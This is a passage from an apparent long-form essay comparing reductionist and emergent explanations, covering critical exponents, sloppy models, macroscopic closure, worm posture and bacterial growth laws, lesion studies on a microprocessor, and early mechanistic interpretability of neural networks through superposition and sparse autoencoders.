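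Only variables with a finite variance approach the Gaussian distribution when they are summed and rescaled in the usual way. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* describes other distributions that are fixed points of similar procedures, all with infinite variance. One is the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the average of 1,024 draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. The Gaussian result also requires the variables to be independent or only weakly related. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) shows that a simple hierarchical model has a critical point where variables are correlated at all scales. The usual rescaling fails at that point, but with a different one the sums can approach a fixed point that is not Gaussian.

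### What fluids and magnets have in common

Real materials have critical points too. In a sealed vessel of water and steam, the difference in density between the two shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at about 374 °C. A magnet similarly loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature of its own. Just below the critical temperature T_c, both the density difference and the magnetisation are proportional to

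(1 − T/T_c)^β,

where β is called a critical exponent. Older theories, in which each molecule or atom responds to the average of all the others, give β = 1/2. Under those theories, bringing the temperature ten times closer to T_c would shrink the difference by a factor of 3.2. The factor in real fluids is closer to 2.1, which corresponds to a β of about 0.326.

*Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* collects measurements of such exponents in an appendix. For hydrogen β is 0.326 ± 0.003, and for germane, a gas made of germanium and hydrogen, it is 0.333 ± 0.008. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek found β to be about 0.335 for manganese fluoride, a crystal in which neighbouring atomic magnets point in opposite directions. In this crystal, the variable that vanishes is the strength of the alternating pattern. A fluid and a magnetic crystal have little in common apart from their symmetry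 and their three dimensions.

Theorists get nearly the same number from the Ising model, a lattice of arrows that point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* gives β = 0.3265 ± 0.0002. It also tests universality directly by calculating another exponent, for how strongly a magnet responds to a weak field, from three models with different microscopic rules. The results are 1.2373, 1.2371 and 1.2368, which agree within their errors. Calculations based on field theory are less straightforward because their series diverge and, as *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* explains, physicists have to resum them with special techniques. One such calculation, in *Minimally subtracted six loop renormalization of O(n)-symmetric φ⁴ theory and critical exponents* (2017),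 gives β = 0.3260 ± 0.0005, which agrees well with the Ising model result.

Some systems with critical points belong to other groups. Arrows that can turn in a plane and liquid helium at its superfluid transition belong to one with an exponent of about 0.349. Renormalization explains the grouping. Changing the number of dimensions or the symmetry changes which fixed point the system approaches, while changing the chemistry usually affects only irrelevant quantities.

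The appendix also notes several remarkable discrepancies in the measurements, and *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) argues that fluids belong to a separate group. The paper cites values of 0.34 to 0.36 for a number of fluids and 0.385 ± 0.016 for heptane. But the power law is exact only in the limit as the temperature approaches T_c. Further away there are corrections, the largest of which varies roughly as the square root of 1 − T/T_c. If this correction had a coefficient of 1, the measured exponent would be about 0.37 at 1% below T_c and 0.331 at 0.01% below. Corrections of this size could account for many of the high values, though each fluid would need to be checked.

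The disagreement between theory and experiment is harder to dismiss for helium. Researchers measured the exponent for helium's heat capacity in microgravity, which removes the pressure differences caused by the liquid's weight, and got −0.0127 ± 0.0003. One precise calculation gives −0.0151 ± 0.0003. The difference is small, but it is several times the stated errors.

### Parameters that hardly matter

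Systems outside physics often have no lattice to coarsen and no symmetry to rely on. A model of a cell's chemistry may have dozens of reaction rates that nobody has measured accurately, yet it can still make good predictions. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues explain that many models respond strongly to a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and only weakly to the remaining "sloppy" ones.

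The sum of two radioactive decays shows how a complicated system can obey a simple law. Suppose y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt), where the rates a and b are both 1.1. After one unit of time, y is 0.666. Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers y by nearly 10%, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by only 0.5%. The sum of the rates is therefore called stiff, because y depends on it strongly, and their difference is called sloppy, because y barely depends on it. An experimenter who measures only y will learn the sum long before the separate rates, but can still predict y fairly well.

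For larger models, researchers compute the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily data could distinguish nearby parameter settings. Each eigenvalue measures the stiffness of one independent combination of parameters, and the eigenvalues are often spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If one eigenvalue is 10 billion times smaller than another, measuring its combination as precisely takes about 10 billion times as much data.

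Machta and colleagues tested how this pattern relates to renormalization. In one model, particles on a line stay put or hop to one of the six nearest sites, with a separate parameter for each of the seven possibilities. After a single step, an observer can read each parameter from where the particles land, so all seven are equally important. After several steps, the combinations corresponding to R, v and D dominate, and the rest become harder and harder to measure. The researchers then simulated a 64 × 64 Ising model with 13 parameters and let the observer see fewer and fewer sites. The two combinations corresponding to the temperature and the external magnetic field remained important while the others became less so, and these are the two quantities that renormalization classifies as relevant.

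Sloppiness can also help simplify a model that has no such symmetry. Transtrum and colleagues describe a model that uses 29 differential equations and 48 parameters to represent how cells respond to a growth factor. A procedure for removing sloppy parameter combinations one at a time reduced it to 6 equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of its parameters combines seven from the original, so a researcher can still trace how each of those seven affects the outcome.

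But sloppiness depends partly on the units and measurements people choose. Changing the unit of a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues, which is why Transtrum and colleagues prefer geometric measures that do not depend on such choices. The choice of measurements matters more. Experiments that measure one parameter at a time show no hierarchy, and a drug that targets a single protein may change something that the usual measurements barely reveal. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that sloppiness is the reason the universe is comprehensible. It may be a large part of the reason, but scientists also choose what to measure, and they may favour quantities that turn out to be easy to model.

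### When a summary can predict itself

A model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, but its state changes, so *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. In parameter-space compression, behaviour depends on only a few combinations of parameters. In state-space compression, a coarse description of the state is enough for prediction. A simple law of motion needs state-space compression. Its macroscopic variables must have closure, meaning that their present values are enough to predict their future values without small-scale detail.

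A system with three states, A₁, A₂ and B, can show what closure requires. If the system is in A₁ or A₂, it moves to B with probability 0.1 at each step. An observer who cannot tell A₁ from A₂ can merge them into a single state, A, and correctly predict that the system leaves A with probability 0.1 at each step. Knowing whether the system was in A₁ or A₂ would not improve the prediction.

Now suppose the probability of leaving A is 0.4 from A₂ and still 0.1 from A₁. If the system is equally likely to start in either, and never moves between them, it leaves A with probability 0.25 at the first step. Systems in A₂ tend to leave sooner, so those that remain are increasingly likely to be in A₁. The probability of leaving falls to 0.22 at the second step and 0.19 at the third. The system therefore appears to have a memory to an observer who sees only A and B. A is not closed, and no single probability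 describes how the system leaves it.

Near-decomposability can produce approximate closure even when the small-scale states are not equivalent, an intermediate case that matters in practice. Suppose the probabilities of leaving A from A₁ and A₂ are 0.001 and 0.004, and the system switches between the two states with probability 0.3 at each step. It then switches so often before leaving that it spends about half its time in each state, and it leaves A with a nearly constant probability of 0.0025. The cubicles in Simon's building behave similarly.

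A Markov chain is "lumpable" if, after some of its states are merged, the merged chain can still be predicted from its present state alone. Rosas and colleagues connect this property to three kinds of closure and prove that two of them, informational and causal closure, are equivalent. A macroscopic variable has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the system's entire microscopic past does. It has causal closure if its own past preserves every distinction in the microscopic past that affects its future.

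The simplest machine that can predict a process has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions. A macroscopic process is computationally closed if merging states in the microscopic process's machine yields the macroscopic process's machine. Informational closure implies computational closure when the macroscopic variable depends only on the present microscopic state. The reverse does not hold, since a merged machine may run consistently but still omit microscopic distinctions that would improve its predictions.

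One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are on the left, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities do not depend on which molecules are where, so the count is closed, meaning that its current value is enough to calculate the probabilities of its next value. With 40 molecules, 30 on the left and q = 1, the count falls to 29 with probability 0.75, and knowing which molecules are on the left would not improve this prediction. This works only if the molecules are interchangeable. If ten were heavy and moved half as often, an observer would need to count the heavy and light molecules separately.

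Closure alone does not make a variable interesting. A component that is pure noise is closed, because nothing about the past helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues' machines identify such cases, since the machine for pure noise has only one state. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) instead require a macroscopic variable to predict something about the system's future that no single part can predict by itself. The odd-or-even total in the ring of cells meets this requirement if the ring starts in a random state, because any one cell is equally likely to be on or off whether the total is odd or even. But the result depends on the choice of parts. If someone redescribed the ring so that this total was one of the parts, that part alone would predict it perfectly. Mediano and colleagues accept this dependence because they think a theory about wholes and parts should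 give different answers for different parts.

These definitions give researchers a test for any system whose small-scale state they can record, including a trained network. They can predict a macroscopic variable from its own past, then add microscopic information and see whether the prediction improves.

### Does renormalization explain things from their parts?

Philosophers disagree about what the success of renormalization means for reductionism. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman distinguishes the question of why a particular fluid behaves as it does near its critical point from the question of why so many different systems behave in the same way. Complete accounts of hydrogen's molecules and of a manganese fluoride crystal might explain how each behaves, but the agreement between them would still look like a coincidence. For Batterman, renormalization explains the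 agreement by showing that most of the details are irrelevant. He also emphasises that this explanation relies on an infinitely large system, because a phase transition is mathematically sharp only in such a system.

Jeremy Butterfield replies in *Less Is Different* (2011) that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to the parts, and reduction as deduction from a theory of the parts. A theorist can deduce such behaviour by letting the number of parts grow to infinity. Butterfield adds that large finite systems already show the behaviour to a good approximation, so the infinite limit is only a convenience. Alexander Franklin argues in *Universality Reduced* (2019) that lower-level physics can account for the assumptions behind the renormalization explanation, though he would keep the higher-level explanation too.

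The sums of waiting times seem to support Butterfield's view of reduction. The rule for cumulants follows entirely from how independent variables add up, and the Gaussian is already a good approximation at 1,024 terms, so no infinite limit is needed. But Batterman is right that simulating waiting times, however accurately, would not show that uniform variables give the same curve. To learn that, we have to study what the same operation does to a whole family of distributions. The explanation is still a deduction from the parts, but it comes from comparing many systems rather than describing one in more detail.

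### Power laws that failed a closer test

Power laws appear near critical points, so some researchers have taken them as signs of a universal mechanism in other systems too. A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α) for some constant α. This distribution forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For years, many researchers drew such a plot, fitted a line by eye or by least squares, and reported a power law.

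Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman re-examined 24 such claims in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), using data on subjects from word frequencies to wars. For each data set, they estimated the exponent and the value above which the law might hold. They then generated many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measured how much each differed from its own best fit. They rejected the power law if fewer than 10% of the artificial samples differed from their fits by as much as the real data did.

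Seven of the 24 data sets did not fit a power law, including those on earthquakes, forest fires, personal wealth and links between websites. The other 17 were consistent with one, but this is weak evidence when a sample is small, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also compared the power law with other curves. They found the evidence convincing only for the frequencies of words in English text.

A common alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. It can arise when many independent factors multiply, without anything like a critical point. Suppose the logarithm has a standard deviation of 3. The slope on a logarithmic plot then steepens by only about 0.26 each time x grows tenfold. If it is −2 at x = 1, it is about −2.5 at x = 100. A straight line through the curve at those two points differs from it by at most about 35% between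 them, which is easy to miss in noisy data. At x = 100,000, however, the line overestimates the frequency by a factor of about 80. People who extend a power law far beyond the data, as they also do with the scaling laws of neural networks, are relying on it where it has been tested least.

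## How have the two strategies fared on cells, worms and brains?

Living things are a closer precedent for trained networks than gases or magnets are. Evolution produced them by selection, so there is no designer who can explain what each part is for, and nobody designs the internal parts of a trained network either. Biologists have also tried both strategies on the same organisms, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

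### The wiring of a worm

The reductionist strategy has an unusually good chance with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Tracking changes in behavioural dynamics using prediction error* reports that the worm's nervous system has only 302 neurons, which connect in much the same pattern in every individual.

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. They photographed very thin slices of worms under an electron microscope and followed each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another, 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells, and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. In 2011 Lav Varshney, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues filled in missing sections of the diagram and counted 6,393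 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions among 279 of the worm's neurons. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues compared eight worms of various ages and found that many connections differed even between genetically identical animals.

The wiring greatly helped explain how worms respond to touch. A worm backs away when someone strokes its head with a hair and moves forward when someone strokes its tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues (1985) traced the likely route of the signal from six touch-sensitive neurons, through five pairs of intermediate neurons, to 69 motor neurons. They then killed selected cells with a laser and watched which responses disappeared. This showed which intermediate neurons a worm needs to back away and which it needs to move forward.

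Nobody has been able to derive the worm's behaviour in general from its wiring diagram. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites the worm as a case where a full map of neurons and connections was not enough. One reason is that the map omits much of what matters, such as how strong each synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, which are hard to tell from a photograph. If ten connections could each be either excitatory or inhibitory, the same diagram fits 1,024 different circuits.

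### Four numbers for a worm's posture

Stephens, Johnson-Kerner and colleagues (2008), in *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans*, studied the worm's body movements rather than its neurons. They filmed nine worms crawling freely for half an hour, which gave them about 60,000 images. They traced a line down the middle of each worm and measured the line's direction at 100 points.

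They then used principal component analysis to find combinations of angles that vary together. Suppose a body had just two angles, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The combination in which both angles rise together would have a variance of 1.9, and the combination in which one rises while the other falls would have a variance of 0.1, so the first would account for 95% of the total variance. For the worm's 100 angles, four combinations account for just over 95%. Any posture is thus approximately a weighted sum of four fixed shapes, which the researchers call "eigenworms", and the four weights are macroscopic variables.

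The first two shapes are waves, and mixing them in changing proportions sends a bend along the body. A single angle, the phase φ, describes how far the wave has travelled, and its rate of change, ω, predicts how fast the worm crawls. The third shape is a bend through the middle of the body, associated with turning. The fourth mostly affects the head and tail. It accounts for little of the total variance, but the worm probably relies on head movements to find food, so a variable's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance.

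The same four shapes still accounted for about 95% of the variance when strong heat pulses made the worms flee. Gyenes and Brown (2016), in *Deriving Shape-Based Features for C. elegans Locomotion Using Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, tried several other methods and also concluded that the worm's shape has close to four dimensions.

A compact description of posture is not yet a law of motion. For crawling, Stephens and colleagues estimated one directly from their films:

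dφ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = F(φ, ω) + noise.

The function F gives the average acceleration of the wave, and the noise is correlated only over short times. Without the noise, the modelled worm always ends up crawling forward, crawling backward or pausing in one of two postures, whatever state it starts in. Biologists already recognised these behaviours, but the researchers had not built them into the equation. A follow-up paper, *The emergence of long timescales and stereotyped behaviors in C. elegans* (Stephens, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2011), used dynamics of this kind to predict the worm's abrupt reversals without adjusting any further parameters.

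The researchers also used the phase to steer worms. When briefly warmed by about 0.1 °C, a worm whose head is swinging towards its belly tends to turn towards its back, and vice versa. If the phase is ignored, the turns to either side average out and seem random, but much of that apparent randomness comes from leaving out the phase. When a computer timed the heat pulses to the phase, 13 of 20 worms curved differently from how they crawled without heat. With pulses at random phases, only one of 20 did.

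The 2008 description had gaps. Stephens and colleagues could not find a separate equation for turning, because turning depends on the crawling wave, and they excluded images in which the worm crossed over itself. *Resolving coiled shapes reveals new reorientation behaviors in C. elegans* returned to those images and, as its title indicates, found behaviours that the earlier analysis had missed. *Networks of Causal Linkage Between Eigenmodes Characterize Behavioral Dynamics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Saberski, Bock and colleagues, 2021) found that every pair of the four shapes interacts, but on timescales that vary from worm to worm, so the shapes are more universal than the way they change.

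Predicting movement also takes more variables than describing posture. A pendulum's position can be described by one angle, but predicting its swing also requires its speed. Greg Stephens writes in *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* (2026) that a foraging worm behaves like a chaotic system with seven dimensions. Six more dimensions appear when the dish contains bacteria to eat, and a suitable mutation removes them. Seven is still far fewer than the worm's 302 neurons, but the number of variables needed depends on the worm's surroundings.

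### Joining wiring, activity and behaviour

Researchers have tried to connect the wiring diagram to the four shapes, since neither explains how neurons produce a movement. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording the others. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because molecules called neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that have no direct connection. The measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

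Adam Atanas, Steven Flavell and colleagues (2023) recorded neurons across the brain while worms moved freely. Many types of neuron responded to several aspects of movement at once, and the relation between a neuron's activity and the worm's behaviour often changed with the worm's state. This makes it hard to assign each neuron one stable role.

Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) put a simulated worm nervous system into a simulated body. The virtual worm zigzagged towards a target much as real worms approach food. The wiring diagram did not contain enough information to build the simulation, so the researchers also used recordings of neural activity. The similar movement is encouraging, but it does not show that the simulation accurately reproduces what happens inside a worm.

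### The growth laws of bacteria

The search for simple laws has gone better for single cells, at least for growth. Microbiologists have known since the 1950s that the ratio of RNA to protein in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* rises linearly with its growth rate. Most of this RNA is in ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues built a predictive theory on this relation in *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression* (2010). Scott, Klumpp and colleagues explained the origin of the relation in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis* (2014).

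Let φ now stand for the share of a cell's protein that belongs to ribosomes and the proteins that work with them. Ribosomes make all the protein, so the growth rate λ depends on how many are active and how fast they work:

λ = γ(φ − 0.07).

Here γ measures the ribosomes' efficiency, and 0.07 is the share at which growth would stop. Ribosomes also need amino acids, which metabolic proteins supply. About 45% of the cell's protein has a share that does not vary with growth, so ribosomal and metabolic proteins have to divide the other 55%. The supply keeps up with demand when

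λ = ν(0.55 − φ),

where ν measures how efficiently the metabolic proteins turn the available food into amino acids. Solving the two equations gives λ = 0.48γν/(γ + ν). The table uses the values that Scott and colleagues give for poor and rich food, and adds a hypothetical antibiotic that halves the ribosomes' efficiency.

| Condition | γ (per hour) | ν (per hour) | Growth rate λ (per hour) | Time to double | Ribosomal share φ |
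|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor food | 5.9 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 49 min | 21% |
| Rich food | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1.40 | 30 min | 31% |
| Rich food and antibiotic | 2.95 | 5.8 | 0.94 | 44 min | 39% |

Poor food and the antibiotic both slow growth, but poor food lowers the ribosomal share while the antibiotic raises it. Growth rate alone therefore can't predict what a cell is made of. In *Bacterial growth*, Klumpp and Hwa (2014) likewise call growth rate a key parameter of the cell's state but not the only one.

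Scott, Hwa and colleagues tested the theory by slowing the ribosomes with antibiotics, and the ribosomal share rose in a straight line as growth fell. They also tested mutants with slow ribosomes, for which the first equation predicts a steeper line relating ribosomal share to growth. De Martino's *Constrained-allocation FBA* reproduces the result, in which the slope closely followed the measured speed of protein production (r² = 0.99).

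A more demanding test was to make cells produce a protein they had no use for. If this protein makes up a share u of the cell's total protein, the share left for growth falls from 0.48 to 0.48 − u. Growth should therefore slow by a quarter when u is 12% and by half when u is 24%. Klumpp and Hwa consider the quantitative prediction of this slowdown a particular success of the theory. The prediction did not require knowing how the cell regulates its ribosomes. Hwa compares the growth laws to Ohm's law, according to Physics Today's *Cell growth, gene expression, and their interdependence* (2011). Engineers could use Ohm's law long before physicists understood how electrons move through a metal.

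*The protein translation machinery is expressed for maximal efficiency in Escherichia coli* (2020) instead derives the relation from the parts, by calculating the most efficient mixture of the components that make protein. The predicted ratio of RNA to protein is nearly linear in growth rate and matches measurements well when cells grow faster than about 0.3 per hour. At slower growth the prediction is slightly too low, probably because slow-growing cells keep a reserve of inactive ribosomes.

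The growth laws are also limited to steady growth, in which everything in the cell doubles at the same rate. In 2014, Klumpp and Hwa could not cite a mechanistic account of what happens when conditions change. For steady growth, the laws may be quite general. *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth* notes that the link between RNA content and growth rate has held for many microbial species.

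These laws describe averages over large populations of cells. Srividya Iyer-Biswas, Charles Wright and their colleagues found regularities in individual cells, including the common curve for cell sizes and the shared clock described at the start. Their review also reports that once a cell's size at birth is known, its ancestors' sizes don't improve predictions of its daughters' sizes. Size at birth is therefore closed, like the count of molecules in the two-chamber gas. When each daughter's size is divided by the average daughter size for mothers of the same size, the results follow one curve for mothers of all sizes.

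The averages help explain how cells stay a normal size. Suppose each cell grows by a fixed amount and then splits in half. A cell born 20% too large has daughters 10% too large on average, and granddaughters 5% too large. But the average can look stable while a few rare cells keep getting larger. Iyer-Biswas and her colleagues derived the exact condition under which sizes remain stable despite random variation, and it is stricter than the condition for an average cell.

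### Two ways to explain a brain

Brains process information, which makes it harder to decide what should count as a law or a part. Marr's three levels help to separate what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the hardware it runs on. He and his colleagues use the example of a cash register. The register adds, so 89 and 12 make 101. It may do this by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, or by adding the binary numbers 1011001 and 1100. Either procedure can run on gears or on silicon. Someone who knows only that the register adds cannot infer which procedure it follows, and someone who has examined only the gears might not realise that it adds. Marr thought that anyone who wants to understand flight should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

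These levels do not match the two strategies exactly, since a reductionist can break an algorithm into steps just as they can break a brain into cells. The contrast David Barack and John Krakauer draw in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021) is closer to the two strategies. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, researchers explain thought by what particular neurons do to the signals they receive and pass on. The knee-jerk reflex is a natural example, since the route from the stretched muscle to the spinal cord and back accounts for the kick. On the Hopfieldian view, researchers explain thought by how the joint state of many neurons moves through a space of possible states, and they treat the identities of individual neurons and their connections as secondary.

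The second view takes its name from the physicist John Hopfield, who published a model of memory in 1982. In a version with 100 model neurons, each neuron can be +1 or −1. The network stores a pattern in its connections, which are +1 between neurons that have the same value in the pattern and −1 between neurons that differ. Each neuron multiplies the others' values by its connections to them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value. If ten neurons start with the wrong value, every neuron's total has the same sign as its stored value and a size of 79 or 81, so the whole pattern returns in a single step. Cutting any one connection changes a total by only 1. A researcher who cut the connections one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they hold the memory.

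Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition. The example supports the more modest claim that a population state may be the right thing to study even when every step follows from the connections. The strengths of those connections still determine which pattern the network retrieves. Using the Hopfieldian approach, Saul Kato, Manuel Zimmer and colleagues (2015) found that activity across much of the worm's brain follows a repeating path in a space of few dimensions, and that different stretches of the path correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning.

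It is less clear that larger brains will have descriptions this simple. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, notes that science has succeeded most when it described complex systems with few parameters, but that some neuroscientists doubt this will work for every neural phenomenon. A preference for simple theories might lead neuroscientists away from a complicated truth. Thompson also describes a trained artificial network that predicted brain responses to sound better than the best hand-designed models. Critics reply that researchers now have two systems they do not understand, the brain and the network.

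### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the right explanation of a brain, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience's standard methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, from the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. Other people had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

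In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

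A neuroscientist who found 186 cells like this in a brain might wrongly conclude that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits. If *Donkey Kong* uses such a circuit before its first frame and the other two games do not, breaking it will stop only *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game that used the circuit would also stop, which would show that the transistors are not specific to *Donkey Kong*.

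Recording from the chip was misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting that brightness.

Methods that look for large-scale patterns did no better. Total activity in a region of the chip had a roughly power-law spectrum. Neuroscientists often take such a spectrum as a sign that a brain is near a critical point, but it would make little sense to explain a processor that way. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them reveals very little about how the chip computes.

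One objection is that a chip is an unfair test. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel and typically have far more inputs, and that evolution works very differently from a small team of engineers. They reply that several differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could record and change anything in it.

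A better objection, which this reply does not answer, is that the difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* lies in the program on the game cartridge, which nobody damaged. There is no reason to expect a general-purpose processor to contain a part for either game. An animal has no separate cartridge, and much of what it learns changes the connections in its brain, so a lesion could in principle remove a specific skill. The same is true of a trained network's weights. The experiment also covered only the start of each game, so the methods had a narrow range of behaviour to analyse. It shows that standard methods can give clear, repeatable results that mislead, but it is weak evidence about how often they do so in brains.

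### What separated success from failure

Chalfie and colleagues succeeded with touch partly because they could isolate the behaviour. A stroke on the head produces one particular movement through a fairly short chain of cells. Starting a video game involves many operations at once, so a broken transistor could stop it for many reasons. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Engineers explain the chip by taking it apart into components such as adders and registers. The reductionist strategy failed on the processor because the researchers worked with single transistors and whole games, and skipped the components in between.

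The simple laws were more informative when something limited what the system could do. A growing bacterium has to divide a fixed total among its proteins, and a worm has a springy body and a limited number of muscles. No comparable limit connected the power law in the chip's activity to the chip's computations. The researchers who studied growth and posture also used their variables to predict the effects of new interventions, such as making a bacterium produce a useless protein or giving a worm a pulse of heat at a chosen moment. The six components of the chip's activity led to no such predictions.

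A law that passes these tests can also help researchers find the parts. When a shortage of carbon slows the growth of *E. coli*, its production of the proteins that break down food rises linearly as growth rate falls. When the shortage is of something else, such as nitrogen, production falls linearly with growth rate. Biologists had known for decades that a small molecule called cAMP regulates these proteins, but not what controlled cAMP. As Klumpp and Hwa recount, the two linear relations led researchers to suspect that substances at the junction between carbon and nitrogen metabolism controlled it. Experiments then identified the substances as α-ketoacids.

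## What are the parts of a trained network?

In the microprocessor, the useful parts were adders and registers, which lie between single transistors and whole games. Nobody has a diagram that marks the corresponding parts of a trained network, so researchers have had to look for them. They began with individual neurons, then tried combinations of neurons and later pieces of the weights, and in 2026 some returned to neurons.

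### A neuron for cats and cars

Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to reverse engineer InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that they could understand much of it. They found that it detects circles by combining curves, dog heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and cars by combining wheels and windows.

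One neuron, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the usual interpretation that cats and cars have no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron just happens to respond to both.

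Polysemantic neurons make it hard to divide a network into parts with separate functions. If switching off 4e:55 makes the network worse at recognising cats, that does not make the neuron a part specifically for cats, just as Jonas and Kording had not found a transistor specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it.

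Two neurons are enough to show how superposition would work. Suppose they have to represent three features, cats, cars and boats. The network can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87).

A picture of a cat makes the first neuron's activation 1 and the second's 0. A later neuron measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. The result for the cat picture is 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and boat. The two false readings are called interference. They do no harm here because the later neurons can replace negative values with zero.

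Interference matters when features occur together. A picture with a cat and a car produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The readings for cat and car are both 0.5, half their full strength, and the reading for boat is −1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

The alternative is to give cats and cars a neuron each and ignore boats. The squared error is then 1 whenever a boat is present. With superposition, the squared error is 0 for a single feature, 0.5 for two and 3 for all three. If each feature independently appears in 5% of pictures, the average error is about 0.004 with superposition and 0.05 without it. If each appears in 80% of pictures, the average is 1.73 with superposition and 0.8 without it. Superposition has the lower average error when each feature appears in fewer than about 46% of pictures.

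Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found the same trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover it. When most features were present most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, often as regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that adding corners to the shape makes features harder to tell apart. With five features in two neurons, for example, "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

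The experiment showed that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition was why 4e:55 responded to both cats and cars. Many researchers nevertheless came to assume that something like superposition was the reason.

### Finding directions with a second network

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher has to work out the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that someone trains on the first one's activations. It works as follows:

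1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one place inside it.
2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of which can be negative.
3. It multiplies each fᵢ by a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to lower ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

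The first term in the last step is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few directions at a time, and λ sets its weight. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction and gives that direction a label, such as "legal language".

The penalty selects the features. In the example with three features, a picture of a car produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with directions along the two neurons' axes can reconstruct this perfectly, using strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary with a direction for cars can do it with a single strength of 1. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the second is better only because its penalty is smaller.

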